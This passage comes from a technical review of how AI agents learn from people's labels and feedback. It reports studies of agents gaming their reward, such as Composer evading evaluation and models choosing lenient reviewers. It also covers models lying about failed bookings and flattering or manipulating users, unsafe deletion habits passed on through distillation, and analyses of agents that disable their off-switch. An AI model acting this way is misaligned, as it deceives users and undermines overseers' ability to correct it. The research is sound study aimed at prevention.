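Suppose there are four possible answers and the system chose the ruled-out answer 5% of the time. A wrong choice has a one-in-three chance of being the answer the specialist happened to rule out, so the true error rate is about three times as high, or 15%. The formula gives the same result, an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

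Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the agent needs more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, it needs n × [1 + (K − 2)/A] complementary labels. In the example, that is about 335 for every 100 ordinary labels. With 16 possible answers (K) and an accuracy (A) of 20%, the agent needs 7,100 for every 100.

In experiments with GPT-5-nano on a general-knowledge test, the accuracy estimate had a standard deviation of 2.4 points with 300 ordinary labels and 8 points with 300 complementary labels. On medical abstracts, the estimates were 70.4% from ordinary labels, 68.8% from complementary labels and 69.7% from a weighted combination, which was the most precise. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, complementary labels alone were too imprecise to be useful.

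Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that design agents automatically. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported the better one. In all the experiments, they generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so they didn't test whether real specialists rule things out reliably. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which some workplace problems have. When a service fails, for instance, the possible answers are its components, and the engineer responsible for each one can often rule it out.

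The formula works only if the agent chooses the specialist at random. If the agent asked only about answers it had already rejected, no specialist could rule out the answer it chose, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

### Should a person's word get full confidence?

Some agents simply trust people completely. Ai, Do and Wang (2026), in *HiLSVA*, describe an assistant that helps scientists turn data such as CT scans and flow simulations into images. It stores lessons as short notes and, before each step of a task, ranks them by

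score = validity × similarity × confidence × recency

Validity is 0 for notes that the system considers outdated and 1 for the rest. Similarity measures how closely a note matches the current step, and recency falls with the time since the note was last confirmed. Confidence is 1 for anything a person has told the system, and the agent rates its own conclusions between 0 and 1.

This rule sensibly guards against agents overrating their own work. Without it, a note that the agent had generously graded at 0.95 could outrank a correction from the user. But the rule goes too far, as the HiLSVA study illustrates. Five of the 12 participants had no background in either the science or the software. The researchers left out a task about finding vortices in a flow because they thought novices could not interpret it reliably. If a novice had commented on that task, the system would have stored the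 comment with the same confidence as an expert's.

Kohli's data are also a reason not to fully trust any one person's answers. Only 179 of the 1,000 sentence pairs got the same answer from at least 80% of people. On the rest, a randomly chosen person had more than a one-in-five chance of disagreeing with the majority. These were subtle questions about wording, and people are probably more reliable about their own jobs, but not perfect.

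The same data do support giving people extra weight. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer key is the majority human answer. Still, an agent that has already asked two models will probably learn more from one person than from a third model.

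A better rule would give a confidence of 1 only to what users say about their own wishes, such as the colours they want in an image. A user's factual claim about vortices should get a confidence based on how often people with that user's background have been right. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the system's performance depends on the quality of the feedback. Their study did not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of having a person involved.

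### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A label can be correct and still teach the agent something unwanted. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other's preferences, even when the output has nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment:

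1. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the animal.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal was.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the effect can be. In one test, a model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves.

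Blank and colleagues attribute this to the models' internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to produce the same numbers shifts in the same direction, which in that model also represents loving cats. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't have this effect.

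The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found transfer between different models to be much weaker, though not absent. Both Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the student had been trained with. They conclude that the effect is fragile. But Cloud and colleagues found it consistently when they trained models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works.

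For agents, inherited habits of action are a greater concern than inherited preferences such as a favourite animal. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts where milder actions were possible. They then had it write plans for harmless tasks, discarded every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. In a simulated workplace where the student's actions took effect, it irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its tasks, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. A student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions did so in 11.2% of tasks, so most of the increase came from the teacher's habit rather than the training itself.

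A second model checked the remaining plans for signs of deletion and removed only one of 1,200, and the habit transferred as strongly as before. Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test where the students only chose an action, three otherwise identical students chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. Students still nearly always complied when the task explicitly forbade destruction.

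Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. The filter itself may have done so. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the remaining set of tasks may have held a pattern that no single plan showed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking such a trait without knowing what the trait is, but tested it on only one model.

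An agent that uses LoRA to learn from a copy of itself meets the main conditions for this effect. A teacher built on a different model greatly reduces the risk but does little to prevent shared errors. These experiments all changed the student's weights, so they don't show what happens when an agent only stores another agent's answers as text. In either case, reading the labels isn't enough, and a builder also needs to test how the agent behaves afterwards.

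### What to store beside each label

People can also deliberately corrupt an agent's stored experience, which is another reason to record the source of every entry. The table shows a record for the agent that processes invoices.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A named colleague in accounts, who looked it up in the tax guide | Finding every label from a source that proves unreliable |
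| Date | Given on 3 March, last confirmed on 1 June | Knowing what to recheck when the rules change |
| Context | The question as the agent asked it, the supplier and the country | Preventing use where the answer doesn't apply |
| Confidence | 0.9, from 100 questions with known answers | Weighing this label against a conflicting one |

If the source is a model, the record should name its version and the model it was built from, since these affect the risk of shared errors and subliminal learning. It should also name any document the source relied on. If two colleagues and a model all took the tax code from the same outdated guide, their three answers amount to one label.

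The agent should record how it obtained the confidence figure. A 0.9 that a model gave itself means much less than a 0.9 measured on questions with known answers, and an agent that stores only the number can't tell them apart later. If the agent uses the label to change its weights, it should also record which update included the label. Otherwise, if the guide turns out to be wrong, the agent's operators can delete the stored entry but won't know which version of the model learned from it.

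## Keeping the agent from steering its teachers

Recording where each label came from helps expose an unreliable source, but it does less to expose an agent that had a reason to prefer one source's answers over another's. An agent can have such a reason when people's answers also determine its score.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that tries to score well while it is still learning its *reward function*, the rule that scores what happens. Such an agent can raise its score by doing better work or by getting feedback that sets an easier standard.

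Suppose a coding assistant has two reviewers. One accepts any code that passes the tests, while the other also requires clear documentation. Only one of them applies the company's real standard, and each is equally likely to be the one. The assistant can score 10 under the lenient standard and 6 under the strict one. If it learns which standard is real and follows it, it will average (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. But if it treats the answer of whichever reviewer it asks as the standard, it can always ask the lenient one and score 10.

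The extra two points are an illusion. If undocumented code is worth only 2 under the strict standard, the assistant's work is worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 on average. The assistant would choose the lenient reviewer even if doing so lost it 1.5 points, because it would still record 8.5. It can raise its recorded score just by choosing whom to ask, without anyone lying or being tricked.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

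Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, with 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

Let h be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and R a reward function. A learning process is a rule that gives P(R | h), the probability of each reward function after each history. Let μ be an environment, which includes what each parent would say, and π the agent's policy for choosing actions.

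A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule P(R | μ) links environments to reward functions so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ

In words, the world settles the right standard, and the agent can only find out which world it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't shift the standard on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

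Σ P(h | π) × e(h), summed over all h

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The same child can be in any of these positions, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
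| Independent answers, each equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Unriggable but influenceable | Both parents offer the same odds, but the choice of parent can change the answer |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent changes the rule and then tries to lose.

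### Why the two properties nearly coincide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that only discovers facts can't change what it will discover on average. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same e(h) after every history, and so with the same best policies. They construct the counterpart as follows:

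1. Take every deterministic environment, meaning every complete list of what the agent would observe after each sequence of actions. Give these environments probabilities that reproduce the original predictions.
2. For each environment, start with the average reward function before the agent acts. Then add the change that each possible observation in that environment would make to the average.
3. Use the total as that environment's reward function. The changes along the path the agent takes add up to e(h). The changes along all other paths cancel on average, because in an unriggable process no action has an expected effect on the standard.

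For the child whose parents answer independently, the starting average is ½B + ½D, where B is the banker's reward function and D is the doctor's. If both parents would say "banker", each answer adds ½B − ½D, bringing the total to 1½B − ½D. If the parents would disagree, the changes cancel and leave ½B + ½D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two environments equally likely, so the average of their reward functions is B.

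The equivalence shows only that the agent behaves as if it were learning facts. These may not be the facts people wanted it to learn, since neither parent holds the standard 1½B − ½D. The chess agent that swaps its rewards also has an uninfluenceable counterpart.

### What the agents did in a small test

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. Money lay one square north of the agent's start and a stethoscope one square south. The father was one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move by trial and error, with 1,000 runs per setting. An ordinary agent accepted the first answer it got from either parent. For a "counterfactual" agent, the only answer that counted was the mother's, which the researchers treated as the true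 standard.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Score by its own standard | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
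| The same answer, unknown in advance | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the agent wasted four moves collecting an answer that was never in doubt. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function. In the second, the agent avoided its teachers because their answer would have lowered its score. Without an answer, it counted both careers as equally likely, so it valued the money at half of 10. Rigging can therefore take the form of not asking.

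### When the worry applies

An agent that asks every new guest's name under a fixed rule has no incentive to steer the answers. The hotel robot learns David's name from his answer, but gains nothing from hearing one name rather than another. The danger arises when answers set the agent's score, the agent's actions affect those answers, and training or planning pushes the agent toward higher scores.

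Rewards for approval or replies can meet all these conditions. When Krishna and colleagues rewarded an agent on Instagram only for getting replies, it drifted to easy questions. An agent rewarded for its own learning progress is also at risk if it grades its own work, since it could appear to improve by grading its early attempts harshly and its later ones generously.

### Models trained on users' reactions

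A commercial coding agent has already learned to ask questions to avoid being penalised. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its agent Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was discarding examples that contained them. Like the agent on the grid that avoided both parents, Composer was avoiding evaluation. Cursor noticed the change in editing through monitoring and corrected the reward, but the extra questions could easily have looked like a sign that the agent was getting better at noticing gaps.

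In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

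Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users in controlled experiments. The model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in clients who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of clients, while treating the others properly.

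The model could target those clients because their messages showed who they were. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when the model can't easily tell users apart. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts where readers had already judged whether the writer was at fault. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of such users in training led the model to clear 3–4 percentage points more of the writers whom readers had found at fault. When training included no such users, the share of these writers it cleared stayed at its original level.

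The model could still distinguish the two groups of writers as well as before, but it had become more likely to clear both. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate at which the model cleared at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead learned to clear nearly all validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault. A workplace agent could similarly learn whom to please if it knows its colleagues well, or lower its standards for everyone if it doesn't.

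Both experiments used simulated users, but real ratings contain a similar incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback on Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways they often regretted. People can mark down an influence only if they notice it. An Anthropic preference model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, neither strongly favoured nor discouraged potentially distorting responses, so the risk seems greater with raw ratings. The study did not test the effect of training on those ratings.

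### The case that uncertainty makes an agent ask

Learning from people can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. In an *assistance game*, the agent tries to give a person what they really want, without knowing what that is. It treats the person's words and actions as evidence of their wishes, so influencing the person's answer doesn't change the agent's goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if not, and stopping is worth 0. The table shows the average value of acting at once and of proposing the action first.

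| Agent's confidence that the person wants the action | Act at once | Propose and wait, if the person never errs | Propose and wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better when the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the person errs at a fixed rate, as in the table, waiting helps only if the person errs less often than the agent. The same was true of the invoice agent's questions.

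Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less when more is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the gain from waiting is

Δ = s² × E[q′(U)] − |m| × P(C)

Here q(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, q′(U) is how fast that chance rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the agent is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad, and less when the agent is confident and expects the person to correct it wrongly.

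This idea works beyond toy problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games and reports that it gave effective help in a Minecraft setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

The argument depends on the agent having a correct model of what people might want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an agent a 10% chance of a sign error. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The faulty agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the person, but the agent calculates 54. Telling the faulty agent to stop has no effect, because whatever it learns about θ, it values the action above the safe alternative, which is worth 1.

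This happens in 5% of cases and loses 2.5 points on average, so the agent is a net loss whatever instructions the person gives. If the designers hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9. A hard-coded stop depends on only one small part of the agent working correctly. But the losses return if the agent can avoid the situation where the person can stop it.

An incomplete list of possible wishes causes a similar failure. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot will disobey even a person's first order if nothing in its model of their preferences would make that order the best choice. If the hotel robot's model covered only speed and courtesy, it could not account for a request to stop photographing guests. Overconfidence also weakens the incentive to wait, so an agent as overconfident about people's wishes as Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents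 were about their own work would defer too rarely.

Even an assistance agent may interfere with its teachers. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), a person wants one of three options, and the agent can manipulate them into naming the option after the one they want. The agent's best policy is to manipulate the person and then correct for the shift in their answer. If it is wrong about the direction of the shift, it does worse than if it had shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

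Giving people more information doesn't reliably solve this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side knows things the other doesn't, making the person better informed can lead the agent to defer to them less. People may also steer the agent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an agent serves several people, each may misrepresent their preferences to get more of what they want. For instance, if the assistant compromises between reviewers, the strict reviewer might exaggerate how much documentation is necessary.

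### Fixing in advance whose answer counts

The counterfactual agent on the grid could not gain by choosing a parent, because only the mother's answer counted. Armstrong and colleagues explain the general method with the example of a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write there in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

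The company could name the reviewer for each of the coding assistant's projects and have that person write down the standard before seeing any of the assistant's work. Naming the reviewer is not enough, because the assistant might still influence that person. Choosing between the two reviewers at random would stop the assistant from picking one, but the wrong reviewer would still set the standard half the time.

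The main drawback is less flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet an agent at work needs corrections from whoever spots a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone correct a fact but let only the named reviewer change the standard.

### Random audits

An audit can remove the incentive for rigging if its result counts toward the agent's reward. Choosing the lenient reviewer gains the assistant 2 points, so if audits catch this 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed 20 points to outweigh the gain on average. The auditor also has to know the true standard.

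Audits should sample the agent's real work, because standard tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on tests for flattery and toxicity. If an agent misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 150 has a 5% chance. Somebody must also have the authority to act on what the audit finds. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o, but the good trial results outweighed their concerns.

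### Separating the asker from the scorer

A separate judge is only a partial safeguard. Williams and colleagues used one model to remove harmful conversations from another's training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking test the agent stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the judge to detect.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' reactions with a rating from a separate model that was not given the users' preferences. When half of the training users were validation-seekers, the share of at-fault writers cleared of blame still rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The separate model could read the users' reactions in the conversation, so it probably inferred their preferences from them.

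A scorer that the agent knows nothing about is harder to target. Williams and colleagues note that this gives paid annotators an advantage over users, though a model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery to the preferences in the feedback and suggests penalising agreement directly, but leaves open whether this would lose other benefits of learning from people. For the coding assistant, a good start would be a scorer that sees the finished code, the written standard and the test results, but not the conversation in which the assistant asked its questions.

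## Learning a new answer without losing old ones

Once an agent has an answer it can trust, it has to store it without damaging what it already knows. How hard this is depends on where the agent stores the answer. Adding a line to a text file doesn't change the other lines, but changing a neural network's weights can alter how it responds to everything. Research from 1989, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) takes as the start of the field, found that a network trained on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first.

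### Why changing weights causes forgetting

Suppose the hotel robot recognises John with a tiny network that has two inputs, one for a beard and one for glasses. Each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The total should be 1 for John and 0 for anyone else. John has a beard and glasses, and both weights are 0.5, so he scores 1.

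David has a beard but no glasses, so he scores 0.5 instead of 0. Training on David's picture lowers the beard weight until his score reaches 0. It doesn't change the glasses weight, because that weight had no effect on David's score. But John now scores only 0.5, because his picture wasn't included in the training to keep his score from falling.

The network could have learned both faces by ignoring beards and relying on glasses. The table shows where several methods end up.

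| Method | Beard weight | Glasses weight | John's score (should be 1) | David's score (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on David | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train on David alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replay John's picture too | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalise changes to the weights | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Allow only changes that keep John's score the same | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

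*Replay* mixes stored examples of the old classes into the training for the new one. It works well, but the hotel would have to keep photographs of past guests. Some systems avoid storing old examples by training a second network to generate imitations of them.

A *penalty on change* needs no old pictures. The table uses the simplest version, which adds the square of each weight's change to the training error. It ends up partly wrong about both guests. Practical versions penalise changes more for weights that mattered more in earlier tasks, but that wouldn't help here because both weights matter equally for John.

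The last row is a form of *orthogonal projection*, which restricts training to changes that don't affect earlier tasks. As the network learns more, fewer such changes remain.

Another approach is to give each task *separate parameters*, so that learning about David can't affect the weights for John. The system then has to know which set to use. Liu and colleagues distinguish task-incremental learning, where the system is told which task each input belongs to, from class-incremental learning, where it isn't told and one model has to choose among all the classes it has learned. The hotel robot has to do class-incremental learning, since it isn't told which batch of training a guest belongs to. They cite a proof that good class-incremental learning requires good novelty detection, so a robot that is poor at spotting strangers will also be poor at telling apart the guests it has learned.

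The remaining option, *frozen features*, is to stop changing the network, which then only converts each input into numbers. The system stores a separate summary of each class. In the example, the robot would record John as (1, 1) and David as (1, 0) separately, so adding David can't change John's record. It would then compare each new face with both records.

### How PLDA learns a new class

PLDA, the image-recognition method from Kaymak and colleagues, works this way:

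1. A network that has already learned from a large collection of images turns each picture into a list of features. PLDA never changes this network.
2. Before deployment, PLDA averages the features of each starting class to get its mean. It also calculates one covariance matrix, which describes how pictures vary within a class, and uses it for every class.
3. At work, PLDA measures each picture's Mahalanobis distance from the classes. It treats the picture as unfamiliar if it is too far from every class that PLDA has learned well, or if it best fits a class that PLDA is still learning.
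4. PLDA asks for the label of each unfamiliar picture. If the answer is a starting class, the question was a false alarm and PLDA changes nothing. If the answer is a new class, PLDA updates that class's mean.
5. After 30 updates, PLDA counts the class as well learned and stops asking about pictures that clearly fit it.

The update in step 4 is a running average. If a class has mean μ from n pictures, a new picture with features z changes the mean to

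μ ← (nμ + z) / (n + 1)

If a feature has a mean of 2.0 over four pictures and a fifth picture has a value of 3.0, the new mean is (4 × 2.0 + 3.0) / 5 = 2.2.

The shared covariance matrix lets PLDA learn from so few pictures. The main network in the tests produces 768 features, so a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 30 pictures of David. PLDA instead assumes that pictures of David vary in the same way as pictures of the guests it has already learned. When Kaymak and colleagues gave each new class its own matrix, accuracy on one image collection fell from 85.28% to 82.90%.

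### What a wrong label does

Suppose pictures of David have a value of 2.0 on some feature, and somebody labels another guest's picture, which has a value of 8.0, as David.

| Pictures labelled "David" so far | Mean if the first label was wrong | Mean if the thirtieth label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both errors have the same effect in the end, but the early one does more harm before then, because after the first picture the robot has only somebody else's face stored as David. It would make sense to check the first few labels of each class more carefully than the later ones.

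Collecting more labels reduces the effect of a single wrong label, but not of errors that recur at a constant rate. If one in ten pictures labelled "David" shows the same other guest, the mean settles around 2.6 however many pictures the robot collects.

The running average does make errors easy to undo, but only if the robot has kept the features of the wrong picture, so that it can subtract them. In the earlier example, removing the fifth picture gives (5 × 2.2 − 3.0) / 4 = 2.0, exactly the old mean.

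Step 4 has a less obvious drawback. PLDA never updates its starting classes, so it can't adjust when they change. If John is one of the starting classes and shaves off his beard, the robot may take him for a stranger and ask his name. It would learn nothing from his answer, so it could ask him again every time he walked past.

### How well PLDA works

Kaymak and colleagues tested PLDA on three standard image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet). In each, PLDA learned half the classes before deployment, then received a stream of pictures from all the classes, with only 50 pictures of each new class.

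They compared PLDA with seven other methods that learn from a stream. These methods don't detect novelty, so the researchers marked which pictures were new. The table gives average accuracy over the three collections for five of the seven. In the first test, pictures of all classes arrived in random order. In the second, the new classes arrived in five groups, one after another, as they might for a robot that moves to a new building every month.

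| Method | How it protects the old classes | Random order | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Trains the network to keep giving its old outputs; stores no pictures | 59.29% | 25.00% |
| AGEM | Adjusts updates that conflict with 5,000 stored pictures | 79.65% | 74.18% |
| GACL | Calculates the new weights with an exact formula; stores no pictures | 80.80% | 80.68% |
| GDumb | Retrains from scratch on 1,000 stored pictures | 83.16% | 81.89% |
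| MIR | Replays those of 5,000 stored pictures that an update would harm most | 85.81% | 77.88% |
| PLDA | Freezes the features and keeps a mean for each class | 87.91% | 87.43% |

The second test is harder for methods that train gradually, because the network has trained repeatedly on other things by the time the last group arrives. MIR, the best competing method in the first test, lost eight points. PLDA lost half a point, since its averages barely depend on the order of the pictures.

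Kaymak and colleagues also trained the whole network on all the classes at once, which they treat as the upper limit. This joint fine-tuning averaged 89.62%, only 1.7 points above PLDA, but it led by more than four points on two of the three image collections. On the third, CIFAR-10, PLDA scored higher, 96.74% to 93.22%, because the training data held 4,500 pictures of each starting class and only 50 of each new one, and fine-tuning works poorly with such an imbalance.

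PLDA's accuracy also depends heavily on the frozen network. The average fell to 77.80% with an older network of similar size, and to 66.71% with a smaller one whose training had excluded anything resembling the test classes. If a robot can't change its features, they must already suit whatever it will meet. It's reasonable to expect this for everyday objects, but not for, say, defects in a factory's own parts.

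PLDA was worse at detecting when to ask than at learning from the answers. Its average F-score for detecting unfamiliar pictures was 78.67. Its precision and recall were about equal, so roughly a fifth of its questions were about classes it had already learned, and it failed to ask about roughly a fifth of the unfamiliar pictures. Using the unfinished means of the classes it was still learning improved detection, particularly on CIFAR-100, where the F-score rose from 74.48 to 79.69.

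A threshold of 30 updates per class was a compromise between accuracy and the number of questions. Compared with a threshold of 50, it reduced the number of questions by 26.28% and accuracy by 0.36%. The number of questions fell by less than the 40% difference between the thresholds, presumably because false alarms continue and some pictures of well-learned classes still look unfamiliar.

Even so, learning 50 new classes at 30 answers each would take 1,500 answers, not counting false alarms. At ten seconds per answer, someone would spend more than four hours answering. In the hotel, David would have to give his name 30 times before the robot stopped treating him as new. The robot could attach one answer to several pictures, but pictures taken in the same minute look alike, so it would learn less from them than from pictures taken on different days.

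An oracle supplied every label in the experiment, so no person bore this burden. The results therefore show that PLDA can learn new answers with very little forgetting, but not whether a robot could get those answers from people, or how accurate it would be if some were wrong.

### Notes and saved skills in language agents

A language-model agent can keep a new answer as a note, a saved skill, a change to its instructions or a change to its weights. The first three don't change the weights, so they don't make the model itself forget anything, but they can still make the agent worse.

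A note does harm if it is wrong or if the agent applies it in the wrong place. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. The correct answer was none. The agent's memory system, which could see the correct answer, stored the lesson that the agent should reply "N/A" if no project passes the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson on three related tasks that did have matching projects, replied "N/A" each time, and failed all eight attempts at each task.

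In a later version, the memory system had no access to the answer and excluded lucky successes. It instead stored a procedure, which was to open the list of the user's projects, sort it by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. The researchers made both changes at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. It does suggest that an agent should ask a colleague for the answer and how they found it.

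Keeping separate notes for different kinds of work also helps. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave an agent a series of code-repair tasks from recurring families. With the same stored instructions, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the agent retrieved only those from the current task's family. In 27 further comparisons, separate memories beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never learned anything by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no memory.

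A saved skill is usually code, which can't fade, but the assumptions in it can stop being true. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) let agents work through up to 20 office-assistant tasks in one session without clearing their files. The agents began writing and reusing scripts without being told to. One script fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so for anyone with more contacts it would miss the rest without reporting an error. Across three models, runs with scripts that stopped at a fixed number succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so harder tasks or weaker models may account for some of the difference.

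Reusing earlier work saved effort, cutting output by 20–60% compared with fresh sessions, both in these tasks and in sequences of up to 40 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their normal success rates, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. However, GPT-5.4 became less reliable on the programming tasks. Its success rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

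Training can reduce how much an agent's performance drops in a long session. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on sequences of office tasks that followed a long earlier session, to match the conditions it would work in. They then tested it on programming tasks, which it had not trained on. It scored 6.0 percentage points lower in one long session than in fresh sessions, while a copy trained on isolated tasks scored 21.9 points lower.

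### Rewriting the instructions

An agent can also add its lessons to the instructions it reads before every task. If the model rewrites all the instructions after each lesson, one bad rewrite can erase the earlier lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed this in an agent that operates simulated apps. After 60 rounds, its instructions had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the instructions to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had without any lessons.

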